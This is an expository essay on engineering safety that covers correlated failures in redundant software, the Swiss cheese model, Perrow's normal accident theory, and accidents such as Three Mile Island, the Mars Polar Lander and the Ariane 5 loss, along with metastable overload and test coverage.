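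Two programs can also fail together without containing the same fault. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in quite different parts of the programs, but the same inputs exposed them. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) proposed a formal model of how this happens and concluded that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent such failures.

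Layers of protection can fail together even when they share no parts, staff or suppliers, because the same conditions can make all of them more likely to fail. Suppose that on 99 of every 100 occasions when three such layers are needed, each layer fails one time in 200. On the remaining occasion, conditions are harder and each layer fails half the time. Overall, each layer fails about once in 100 occasions, but all three fail together about once in 800, nearly always when conditions are hard. A bad storm creates hard conditions for a hospital because it can cut the grid supply, flood the generator room and keep the night staff at home.

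### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics of the result were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose group had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than the rigorous process developed at UCLA. They said the specification was only six pages long, the programs were short, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. In its own experiment, with six programs in six languages, the UCLA group had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

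In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that because a voter compares outputs, it matters whether programs fail on the same input, not whether their faults are identical. They found no test of independence in the UCLA papers. They said the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. They also cited a later experiment with 20 programs, written at four universities by a method close to UCLA's. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, analysed the results and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

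The critics were right that an experiment with students and short programs cannot establish what happens in industry, and Knight and Leveson had already said that their result might not extend to other programs. But the claim that a better process would make failures independent was a conjecture, and according to Knight and Leveson, the NASA result is evidence against it.

Voting still reduced failures in both experiments. In the reply, Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 700 per million inputs for a single program and 40 for three programs with a majority vote, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the rate with voting would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of about 40. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures about 30-fold,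 from 6,000 per million to 200.

Some designs also rely less on diversity. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, which used two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could then use backup procedures to continue and land safely. A wrong command could get past this check only if both programs were wrong in nearly the same way at the same moment.

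The error matters most when the required failure rate is extremely low. US regulators interpret the standard for critical systems on airliners as at most one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, testers would need about 114,000 years of operation, on average, to see one failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at failure rates this low, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom. Engineers can therefore measure a modest gain from extra software versions, but they cannot establish a rate of one in a billion by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

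Cost also used to limit N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply, though programs from similar models may share mistakes.

### When the backup causes the trouble

Redundancy also needs its own software to compare the channels, identify the faulty one and switch it off. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft that used two versions of its computer-based control system. Errors in the redundancy management system, which engineers had added to protect against software errors, caused all the software problems found in flight tests, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

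Leveson's source is a 1988 report by the NASA engineer Dale Mackall, apparently *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*. The aircraft was probably the AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter with three flight control computers that Mackall (1983) described. *Design for validation*, a paper on avionics for civil airliners, gives a milder account of the AFTI/F-16. It attributes most of the in-flight anomalies to design oversights in integrating separately developed systems, and many of those anomalies to unexpected interactions between the redundancy management and the computers running unsynchronised. The accounts need not conflict, since Leveson refers only to software problems.

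The AFTI/F-16's developers left its computers unsynchronised to remove a shared cause of failure. They believed that a single lightning strike or burst of electromagnetic interference was more likely to disable synchronised computers. But unsynchronised computers can read the same sensor at slightly different moments and disagree even when all of them are working correctly. The management software then has to distinguish harmless disagreements from faults.

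One can add this risk to the beta-factor formula as a third term, m, the probability that the management system itself causes all the layers to fail on a given demand. With the earlier figures and an m of two in 1,000, all three layers fail together on about three demands in 1,000, compared with ten for a single layer. If m exceeds about nine in 1,000, a single layer with no management system would be safer.

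The flight tests do not prove that the NASA aircraft had passed that threshold. Its control software made no errors during the tests, so the redundancy had none to catch, but the redundancy might have been worth having over a longer service life. The same doubt applies to the backup copper line in El Dorado.

### The accidents that remain

Defences also affect which accidents people can study. Suppose that each year a factory has 1,000 faults that occur alone and ten pairs of faults that occur together. Without defences, each lone fault or pair causes an accident, so 99 per cent of the 1,010 accidents have a single cause. Engineers then add a defence that stops any lone fault but not two at once. The factory now has ten accidents a year, all with two causes, although the same faults still occur.

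Cook's observation that catastrophes involve several flaws is partly a selection effect, because the defences he describes stop most single faults before they cause an accident that anyone would investigate. His claim can still be true of well-defended operations. But someone who studies only accidents may conclude that single faults are harmless by nature, and remove the defences that make them harmless in order to save money.

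The number of factors in an accident also rises with the number of layers. An accident that gets past three defences has at least four factors, the original fault and three failed defences, but these may not be separate. In the beta-factor example, only about one triple failure in 1,400 is a true coincidence. In the rest, a single shared cause disables all three layers. That cause should appear on a fault tree as one event that can defeat every layer, like the failure of the hospital's distribution board. This is a problem for Cook's argument, because an accident with a long list of failed defences can still come from one weak point.

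Records of the faults that defences stopped would help correct the bias. Reason argues for collecting near misses for a similar reason: without them, an organisation cannot know where the limits of safe operation are until it has an accident. In the factory, such records would include the 1,000 lone faults a year that are missing from the accident files.

### The critics and Reason's reply

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Leveson objected in 2011 that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and leaves it partly to chance whether the holes line up. The objection is serious for anyone who uses the model to estimate risk, because they may multiply the layers' failure rates as if the layers failed independently. It is less fair to Reason's own theory. He wrote that mishaps are far from random and tend to fall into recurrent patterns, and his 1993 version of the model had a separate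 arrow, left out of the popular version, for the direct effect of management decisions on barriers.

In *Safety III* (2020), Leveson argues that the Swiss cheese model is another form of Heinrich's row of dominoes, a linear chain in which each event is necessary and sufficient for the next. She also doubts that the model can represent a combination of failures, and says that design errors seem to be missing from it. These arguments are weaker. A hole in one slice does not produce a hole in the next, holes that line up are a combination of failures, and Reason names design deficiencies among the effects of latent conditions.

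The criticism of linearity is stronger when applied to feedback. An arrow that passes once through a row of slices cannot show how the slices affect each other over time. If the hospital's generator starts reliably for years, managers may stop worrying about the ward batteries, so a hole opens in one defence because another works well. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, calls the model "complex linear" for a related reason, and Sidney Dekker warns that such thinking can lead people to check each part but neglect the whole.

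Other critics find the model too vague to apply because it doesn't specify what counts as a slice or a hole in a real workplace. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a questionnaire for health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only 30 per cent of them identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half misread the arrow as leading to an error instead of an accident.

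Larouzee and Le Coze nevertheless defend the model, mainly because it gives people in different professions a shared picture and draws attention to senior managers as well as front-line staff. They also suggest that some of the criticism has commercial motives, since consultants sell rival models. Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy too, but commercial interests on either side don't affect whether barriers fail independently.

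Reason eventually claimed less for the model than many of its users did. In 1997 he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards tracing accidents to errors remote in time and place. In a 2006 report with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès, he conceded that the model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods" and said he had never meant it as a scientific model at that level. In 2008 he still called it systemic, but judged it by its practical usefulness. A hospital can use the model as a reminder to look for weak layers, but someone has to find out what the generator and the ward batteries share to learn whether they will fail together.

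## How can an accident happen when every part works as designed?

In a case Leveson takes from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz, a chemical reactor in England overheated and vented its contents into the air, although none of its equipment had broken down. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to the reactor. The programmers had been told to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all its settings alone if anything went wrong in the plant. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and held its settings. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low while the reaction heated up.

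The reactor would still have overheated if it had had backups of the same design, or if the owners had replaced every part with a flawless copy built to the same specification. Asking whether flawless copies would have changed the outcome is useful for other accidents too, because it separates faults in the parts from faults in how the parts fit together.

### Complexity and coupling

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, traced some accidents to two properties of the whole system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see or understand at the time. In the English plant, the gearbox oil and the cooling water were connected only because one computer dealt with both. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene, and in the plant nobody could pause the reaction to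 check the oil.

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, sorts systems by both properties. A shortened version of his chart looks like this:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail and marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools | Universities, mining, government agencies with several goals |

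Perrow expects "normal accidents" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He calls them normal because they follow from the nature of the system, though they may be rare. A breakdown halfway along an assembly line stops the line without causing surprises elsewhere, and the workers can take their time over the repair. Universities are complex, but timetable problems can usually wait. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of the book, describes many health care organisations as complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals as also tightly coupled.

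### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two separate water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core, and the secondary circuit used that heat to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer regulated the pressure in the primary circuit. The sequence below comes from Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

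| What happened | What the operators saw or believed |
|---|---|
| At about 4 a.m. the main pumps feeding the secondary circuit stop. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. | A fault outside the nuclear part of the plant |
| Backup water cannot reach the secondary circuit, because someone left two valves closed after a routine test. | The valves should be open |
| Pressure rises in the primary circuit. A relief valve opens to reduce it, then sticks open. | The indicator shows a closed valve, because it registers only the signal sent to the valve |
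| Cooling water escapes as steam, and emergency pumps inject more. | The water level in the pressurizer is rising, and no instrument shows the level in the core |
| The operators cut back the emergency water. | They fear filling the pressurizer completely, which can damage the plant |
| The main coolant pumps vibrate, and the operators turn them off. The core loses its water cover and partly melts. | So many alarms sound that the operators turn some off, and the computer printout falls an hour and a half behind |

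The accident released little radiation. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, said one valve had failed and the operators had then not followed correct procedures. Perrow replied that the operators had done what some of the company's own experts would have advised. The operators had to decide about the emergency water before they could know what kind of leak they had. Temperature readings from the relief valve's drain pipe might have helped, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the crew could not rely on them. "The system caused the accident, not the operators," Perrow wrote in his book, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

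In Perrow's account, a normal accident combines several equipment and design failures with actions that look like errors only afterwards. The warnings make sense only in retrospect, and the failures do far more harm together than they would separately.

Not every part worked at Three Mile Island. The accident would have been prevented if the relief valve had closed, and about a week afterwards the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential human, design and mechanical failures. Leveson uses Perrow's term "system accident" more narrowly than he does, for accidents that arise from interactions among components and not from the failure of individual ones. The operators' most damaging decision fits her definition, because the valve indicator and the pressurizer gauge both worked as designed but together misled the operators about the state of the core.

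### Safety as a control problem

By about 2000, Leveson was discouraged that engineers' careful safety analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from a controller, which is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to keep it within safe limits. The controller relies on a process model, which represents the state of the process, and corrects that model using feedback. If the model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still cause a loss.

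NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way on 3 December 1999. The landing software had to switch off the descent engines at touchdown, and each of the three legs carried a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal, which the software stored. At 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown data. It would have found the stored signal and shut off the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4.

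A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory judged this the most probable cause in 2000. Nobody can confirm it, because the lander sent no data during its descent. Engineers on the project knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention it. A system test might have revealed the problem, but someone had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signals did not appear. The team did not repeat the test with the correct wiring.

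Leveson counts the lander as a system accident because its components met their specified requirements. A second NASA review blamed inadequate software design and testing. The two judgements differ mainly in their standards. The program met its written requirements, but those requirements left out information that a landing program needed. A flawless copy of the program would have shut off the engines at the same height, so greater reliability in Leveson's sense would not have saved the lander.

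People can hold false process models too. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart gave its identifier as R, so one of them typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The crash killed 159 people.

| | Mars Polar Lander | Three Mile Island | Flight to Cali |
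|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Landing software | Operators | Pilots |
| Belief | The lander is on the ground | The relief valve is closed and water covers the core | The computer will steer towards Rozo |
| Fact | It is 40 metres up | The valve is open and the core is losing water | The computer is steering towards Romeo |
| Source of the false belief | A stored signal from the unfolding legs | The valve indicator and the pressurizer gauge | A chart that used a different identifier from the database |
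| Action | Shut off the engines | Cut back the emergency water | Entered R and let the aircraft turn |

STAMP also includes the managers and regulators who control the people and programs below them. The lander project's managers relied on feedback from tests, and the wiring error had made that feedback misleading. This explains why the software flaw was still there at launch, which an analysis of the software alone would not.

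STAMP is so broad that, after almost any accident, an investigator can find a controller whose model of the system was wrong. This makes STAMP hard to refute, and Reason's Swiss cheese model has a similar weakness. STAMP also doesn't give the probability of an accident. Its practical value depends on whether looking for unsafe control actions in advance, as its companion method STPA does, finds problems that a search for breakable parts misses, which engineers can check.

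### Overload that outlasts its cause

Large computer services contain many small controllers. For example, a program often resends a request if a server doesn't answer within a second or so. This works well if the network lost the first request, but if the server is overloaded, the repeat adds to its load.

Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second and receives 280. A client that gets no answer within one second retries once. Then something halves the server's speed for ten seconds. A queue builds up, and after about two seconds the clients start to retry, which soon doubles the traffic to 560 requests a second. By the time the slowdown ends, about 3,500 requests are waiting, which is nearly twelve seconds of work at full speed.

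The server is now as fast as it was before, but almost all the requests it processes are from senders that have stopped waiting. New requests also time out, so their senders retry as well. Requests still arrive at 560 a second and leave at only 300, so the queue grows by 260 a second.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this a metastable failure. A temporary trigger starts the overload, and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger is gone. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers, health care researchers and others already knew of similar problems.

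A follow-up by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, gives a formula for the load at which the danger begins. Let C be the server's normal capacity and w the largest factor by which the feedback loop can worsen the overload. The server will always recover by itself, once the trigger has gone, if its normal load is below

C / w.

In the example, w is 2 because each request can turn into two, so the threshold is 300/2 = 150. Allowing two retries would lower it to 100, and with unlimited retries no load would be safe. At 280 requests a second the server seems healthy, but losing about 7 per cent of its capacity would overload it. Whether it then recovers depends on how long the loss lasts, because a short one may end before the retries build up.

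Companies accept this risk because staying below the threshold is expensive. In the example, it would take nearly twice as many servers. Huang and colleagues also describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second behind a cache, which stores ready answers and handles 90 per cent of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, and the resulting timeouts can stop the cache from refilling.

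Once the loop is running, repairing the original fault is not enough to end the overload. Engineers could turn off the retries, but the servers would then have only enough spare capacity to clear 20 queued requests a second. After ten minutes of overload, the queue would hold about 160,000 requests and take more than two hours to clear. This helps explain why engineers sometimes restart servers to empty the queue. They can also add capacity or turn some users away. Microsoft had a similar problem in November 2026, when waiting users overloaded the gateway servers that its engineers had just brought back.

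To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports, more than 600 according to slides by Huang (2022). They identified 21 metastable failures. The paper's total of 22 apparently includes one at Twitter that they describe from inside the company.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How long did they last? | From about ten minutes to just over three days, most often 4 to 10 hours |
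| What triggered them? | Engineers' errors or latent bugs in about 45 per cent, surges in load in about 35 per cent |
| Did several triggers combine? | Yes, in about 45 per cent |
| What kept them going? | Retries in more than half |
| How did engineers end them? | By directly reducing the load in more than 55 per cent |

The 21 cases are only about 3 per cent of the reports. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud provider, similarly describes such failures as rare and ordinary protections as enough for the vast majority of faults. The share is higher among the worst outages, with metastable failures causing at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. These numbers are rough, because many reports contained few details and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. Three of the study's eight authors also helped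 write the 2021 paper, so an independent count would be useful.

Many of these outages began with a real fault, so flawless copies might have prevented them, but they would not have stopped the loop once it had started. The Twitter failure came during a test with peak traffic on a busy day. Long queues of work filled the servers' memory, so the automatic process that frees memory took longer. This slowed the servers, which made the queues even longer. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service. By contrast, a database cluster that normally ran at 10 to 30 per cent of its capacity recovered by itself after a large surge, as the formula predicts.

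### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought that some systems would have normal accidents however well people ran them. He argued that complex systems need operators who are free to work out what is happening and respond to it, while tightly coupled systems need central control and well-rehearsed responses because there is no time to improvise. He doubted that an organisation could provide both, and recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

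A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. From the mid-1980s, they worked with the psychologist Karl Weick and observed air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier, orders normally pass down through the ranks, but during flight operations even a junior sailor can halt a landing. Weick argued that shared values and training let an organisation combine central control with independent action. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe tell of a seaman who reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Airborne planes had to divert to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day the seaman's commanders formally praised him.

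These high-reliability studies count against Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine the two kinds of control. They are weaker evidence on whether accidents are inevitable, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones. The cases also may not belong at the top right of Perrow's chart. A carrier that can send its planes ashore while the crew searches the deck has some slack. Perrow also thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

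Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow for a different reason. An interaction that nobody can foresee today may become a standard item on an engineer's checklist. In the early nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines often exploded, and safety devices did not solve the problem because engineers did not understand what happened inside the boilers. Once they did, accident rates fell rapidly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* similarly calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic".

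The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accidental war, and no such war had occurred. Sagan still found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused this alarm to signal that interceptors with nuclear weapons should take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

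Sagan also found that safeguards could create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near the American base at Thule, in Greenland. The bomber was there partly to watch the early-warning radar, so that commanders who lost contact with the radar could tell a broken link from an attack. If the bomber had crashed into the radar station, it could have cut the link, and commanders might have mistaken the loss of contact for the start of a war.

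Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow on the whole. La Porte answered in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that high-reliability researchers had never claimed organisations could be free of accidents. The close calls do not settle the dispute, since each can count as proof of danger or that someone caught the problem. The officer at Volk Field was lucky to arrive in time, but he also did what a high-reliability researcher would hope for.

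The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that few accidents fit Perrow's definition and that the theory's main terms are too vague. Perrow largely accepted the first point, and did not count the Bhopal gas leak or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents. His own work supports the second point, since in 1981 he named electrical power distribution as a system in which normal accidents could do considerable harm, but his later chart puts power grids on the linear side. For computer services, the gap between the normal load and C / w gives a rough measure of vulnerability, but nobody has an equally simple measure for a nuclear plant or a hospital.

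In 2001 Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a management failure, not a normal accident. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of relief valve had failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. They found the fault before it damaged the core, helped by the plant running at only 9 per cent of capacity. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox then wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants, but it did so only after Three Mile Island. Perrow thought such warnings stand out only in hindsight, because US plants sent the NRC about 2,000 reports a year.

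Hopkins has the stronger argument here, because the memos concerned the same equipment and the same mistaken action. Perrow can fairly reply that the right advice was not obvious, because the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the revised version was closer to the old instructions.

In 1981 Perrow also predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants over the next five years, or about 400 reactor-years. "Near accident" is too vague to count reliably, but core meltdowns are easier to count. Since 1979, American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. When an event has not happened in n years, a standard rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that limit is roughly one meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet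 of 94 reactors would have a meltdown about every 14 years on average. The record is consistent with the NRC's claim that better instruments, training and oversight have reduced the risk, but it does not prove that the risk has been eliminated.

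## Why do wrong assumptions stay hidden until something fails?

Many of the failures described so far involved an assumption that had been false for some time. An assumption here is anything a design or procedure relies on being true, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The hospital's staff relied on a starter battery that had gone flat, and Microsoft relied on load tests that mostly used machines weaker than its newest ones. A wrong assumption can stay hidden even from people who look for it. Before the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost, engineers had discussed one such assumption, agreed on it and tested the equipment that depended on it.

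### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course about 37 seconds after its ignition sequence began, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One guided the rocket and the other was its backup, and both had the same hardware and software. Engineers had taken the design almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4 rocket.

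The software included a routine for aligning the unit on the launch pad. The routine had no purpose after lift-off, but on earlier Arianes engineers let it run on for a while so that they could restart the countdown after a last-moment pause without realigning the unit, which took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. The routine therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

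After lift-off, Ariane 5's alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed the limit. The conversion produced an error, and the standby inertial reference unit shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not occurred, the computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

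Engineers had searched the code for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. Checking all of them would have taken computing time, and the project had limited the computer's workload to 80 per cent. The engineers protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that each of the three either had a physical limit or would stay far below the maximum.

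They were right for Ariane 4. Suppose the value rose steadily during flight and reached the limit after 30 seconds on Ariane 5. If it rose a fifth as fast on Ariane 4, it would have taken 150 seconds to reach the limit. The routine stopped after 40 seconds, when the value would have been only about 27 per cent of the limit. Real rockets don't gain speed so evenly, but this rough figure shows why the margin looked safe.

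Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to leave the three variables unchecked, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse them. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification. The source code gave no reason for the missing checks, so a later reviewer could see that a check was absent but not which facts were supposed to make that safe.

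One bad number led to the loss of the rocket because of a second assumption, that faults would be random hardware failures. The programme's engineers were used to such failures, for which it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and switch to the backup. The specification therefore required a shutdown after any error of this kind. But both units had the same design error, so the rule shut down two computers that had nothing physically wrong with them. The board thought they could have kept supplying their best estimates.

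The accident had several contributing factors, as Cook would expect. Stopping the routine at lift-off or checking the conversion would have prevented it, and keeping the processors running might have. But all these factors were part of the design, so the accident required no further fault on launch day.

### How assumptions become false

In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), Leveson distinguishes between assumptions that were wrong from the start and assumptions that became wrong later because the system, the way people use it or its surroundings changed. For example, equipment can wear out in ways the designers did not expect, operators can start to take shortcuts, and airspace can become more crowded than the designers of an air traffic control system had considered.

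| Operation | Assumption | How it came to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Horizontal bias stays far below the limit | It was true of Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different trajectory |
| Chemical plant in Bhopal, India | Refrigeration keeps a toxic chemical cool, and an alarm gives early warning if it warms up | Staff turned off the refrigeration, probably to save money, and raised the alarm threshold to match |
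| Deepwater Horizon drilling rig | The redundant means of sealing the well will not fail together | It was false from the start, because they shared a cause of failure |
| Boeing 787 | A dangerous battery failure happens once in 10 million flight hours | It was false from the start, and two happened in the first 52,000 hours |

Experience can sometimes expose a false assumption quickly, as it did with the battery estimate. If the assumed failure rate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about one in 74,000, so the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

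Raising the alarm threshold at Bhopal also removed evidence of danger. With the refrigeration off, the methyl isocyanate was warmer, and the alarm would have kept sounding at the old threshold. The higher threshold prevented that, but the alarm could no longer give early warning of a rise in temperature. In 1984 the plant released a cloud of the chemical in one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

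Reuse is risky because a system's good record can hide differences between its old use and its new one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to that of Ariane 4. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The tanker's record was genuine, as Ariane 4's was, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

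An assumption can also be false for years without causing harm. The alignment routine relied on the rocket standing still at a known position. This was false for about 40 seconds of every Ariane 4 flight, when the routine treated the climbing rocket's movements as sensor errors. Nothing in flight used the result and the numbers stayed within range, so engineers saw a series of successful flights and no sign that the software was doing anything inappropriate.

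### Why tests share the designers' assumptions

Testing can miss false assumptions because whoever decides what to test usually works from the same specification and theory as the designers. The supplier of Ariane's guidance unit tested it against heat, vibration and other physical stresses beyond the levels expected on Ariane 5. It did not test the unit on the Ariane 5 trajectory because the specification did not include that trajectory.

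The project had another chance to find the error when it ran many simulations of the complete flight. These included other real equipment, but software models replaced the two guidance units. The project had originally planned to use the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified and partly because the test electronics could not supply precise enough signals. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid. But because the models always supplied proper guidance data, the simulations could not show that the real units would stop supplying it. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure.

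*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, reports that tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections, so the testing was not careless in general. The tests and reviews were good at finding departures from the specification, but the specification itself left out the fact that mattered.

An accident over Hawaii shows a harder version of the problem. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot section of the cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), the sociologist John Downer explains why the accident astonished engineers. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels, with straps between them to stop cracks from spreading. A rupture should have opened a single small flap and let the air out safely. As an extra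 safeguard, the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

Boeing's engineers believed that the worst fuselage rupture would come from a broken engine blade, so they tested this by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section. The skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section 150,000 times, twice the number of cycles in its design life, and found no major cracks.

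The test section was new and properly glued, and it stood in a dry laboratory, but the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty bonding between its metal sheets, and flew in warm, salty air. Salt water got between the sheets and corroded them, which put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches. Engineers had believed that no crack could grow that much between two inspections.

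Boeing's engineers could not reproduce everything that happens to an aircraft in two decades, so they had to choose which conditions to test. They counted pressurisation cycles because, under their theory of metal fatigue, cycles mattered most. They would have learned little about the combined effect of age, salt and bad glue even from a million more cycles. Repeating a test makes people more confident in the result, but the result still applies only to the conditions tested.

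### The number of combinations

Testers who distrusted every assumption would still face too many combinations of conditions to test. Suppose an operation has 20 conditions, each either true or false, such as "a backup is running" or "traffic is high". These can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Testing them all at one per minute would take about two years.

Covering every pair of conditions is far easier. The 20 conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 760 pairwise settings. Each test covers 190 of them.

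Eight well-chosen tests cover all 760 on/off combinations for pairs of the 20 conditions. In the first test, every condition is off, which covers the case where both conditions in a pair are off. In the other seven, each condition is on in exactly four tests, with a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for the 20 conditions. Any two conditions are on together at least once, because two sets of four cannot fit into seven tests without overlapping. Since no two sets are the same, each condition is also on at least once while the other is off.

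These eight tests might still miss a failure that needs three conditions. Microsoft says its defect caused the outage when Teams traffic had moved to the gateway, some servers were out of service and American traffic was at its peak. A set of tests could include every pair of these conditions without ever combining all three. With 20 conditions, there are 9,120 settings to cover for groups of three and 77,520 for groups of four.

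The number of possible combinations does not explain why testing missed the Ariane 5 fault, though. A test needed to combine only two things to expose it, the real guidance software and the real trajectory. Adding a twenty-first condition to the example doubles the number of full combinations but adds only 80 pairs of settings, and eight tests can still cover every pair. Including the trajectory would have required little extra testing, but a method for combining listed conditions cannot supply one that is missing from the list.

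### Drift

Ordinary work gradually makes some assumptions false, without anyone deciding to change the design. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

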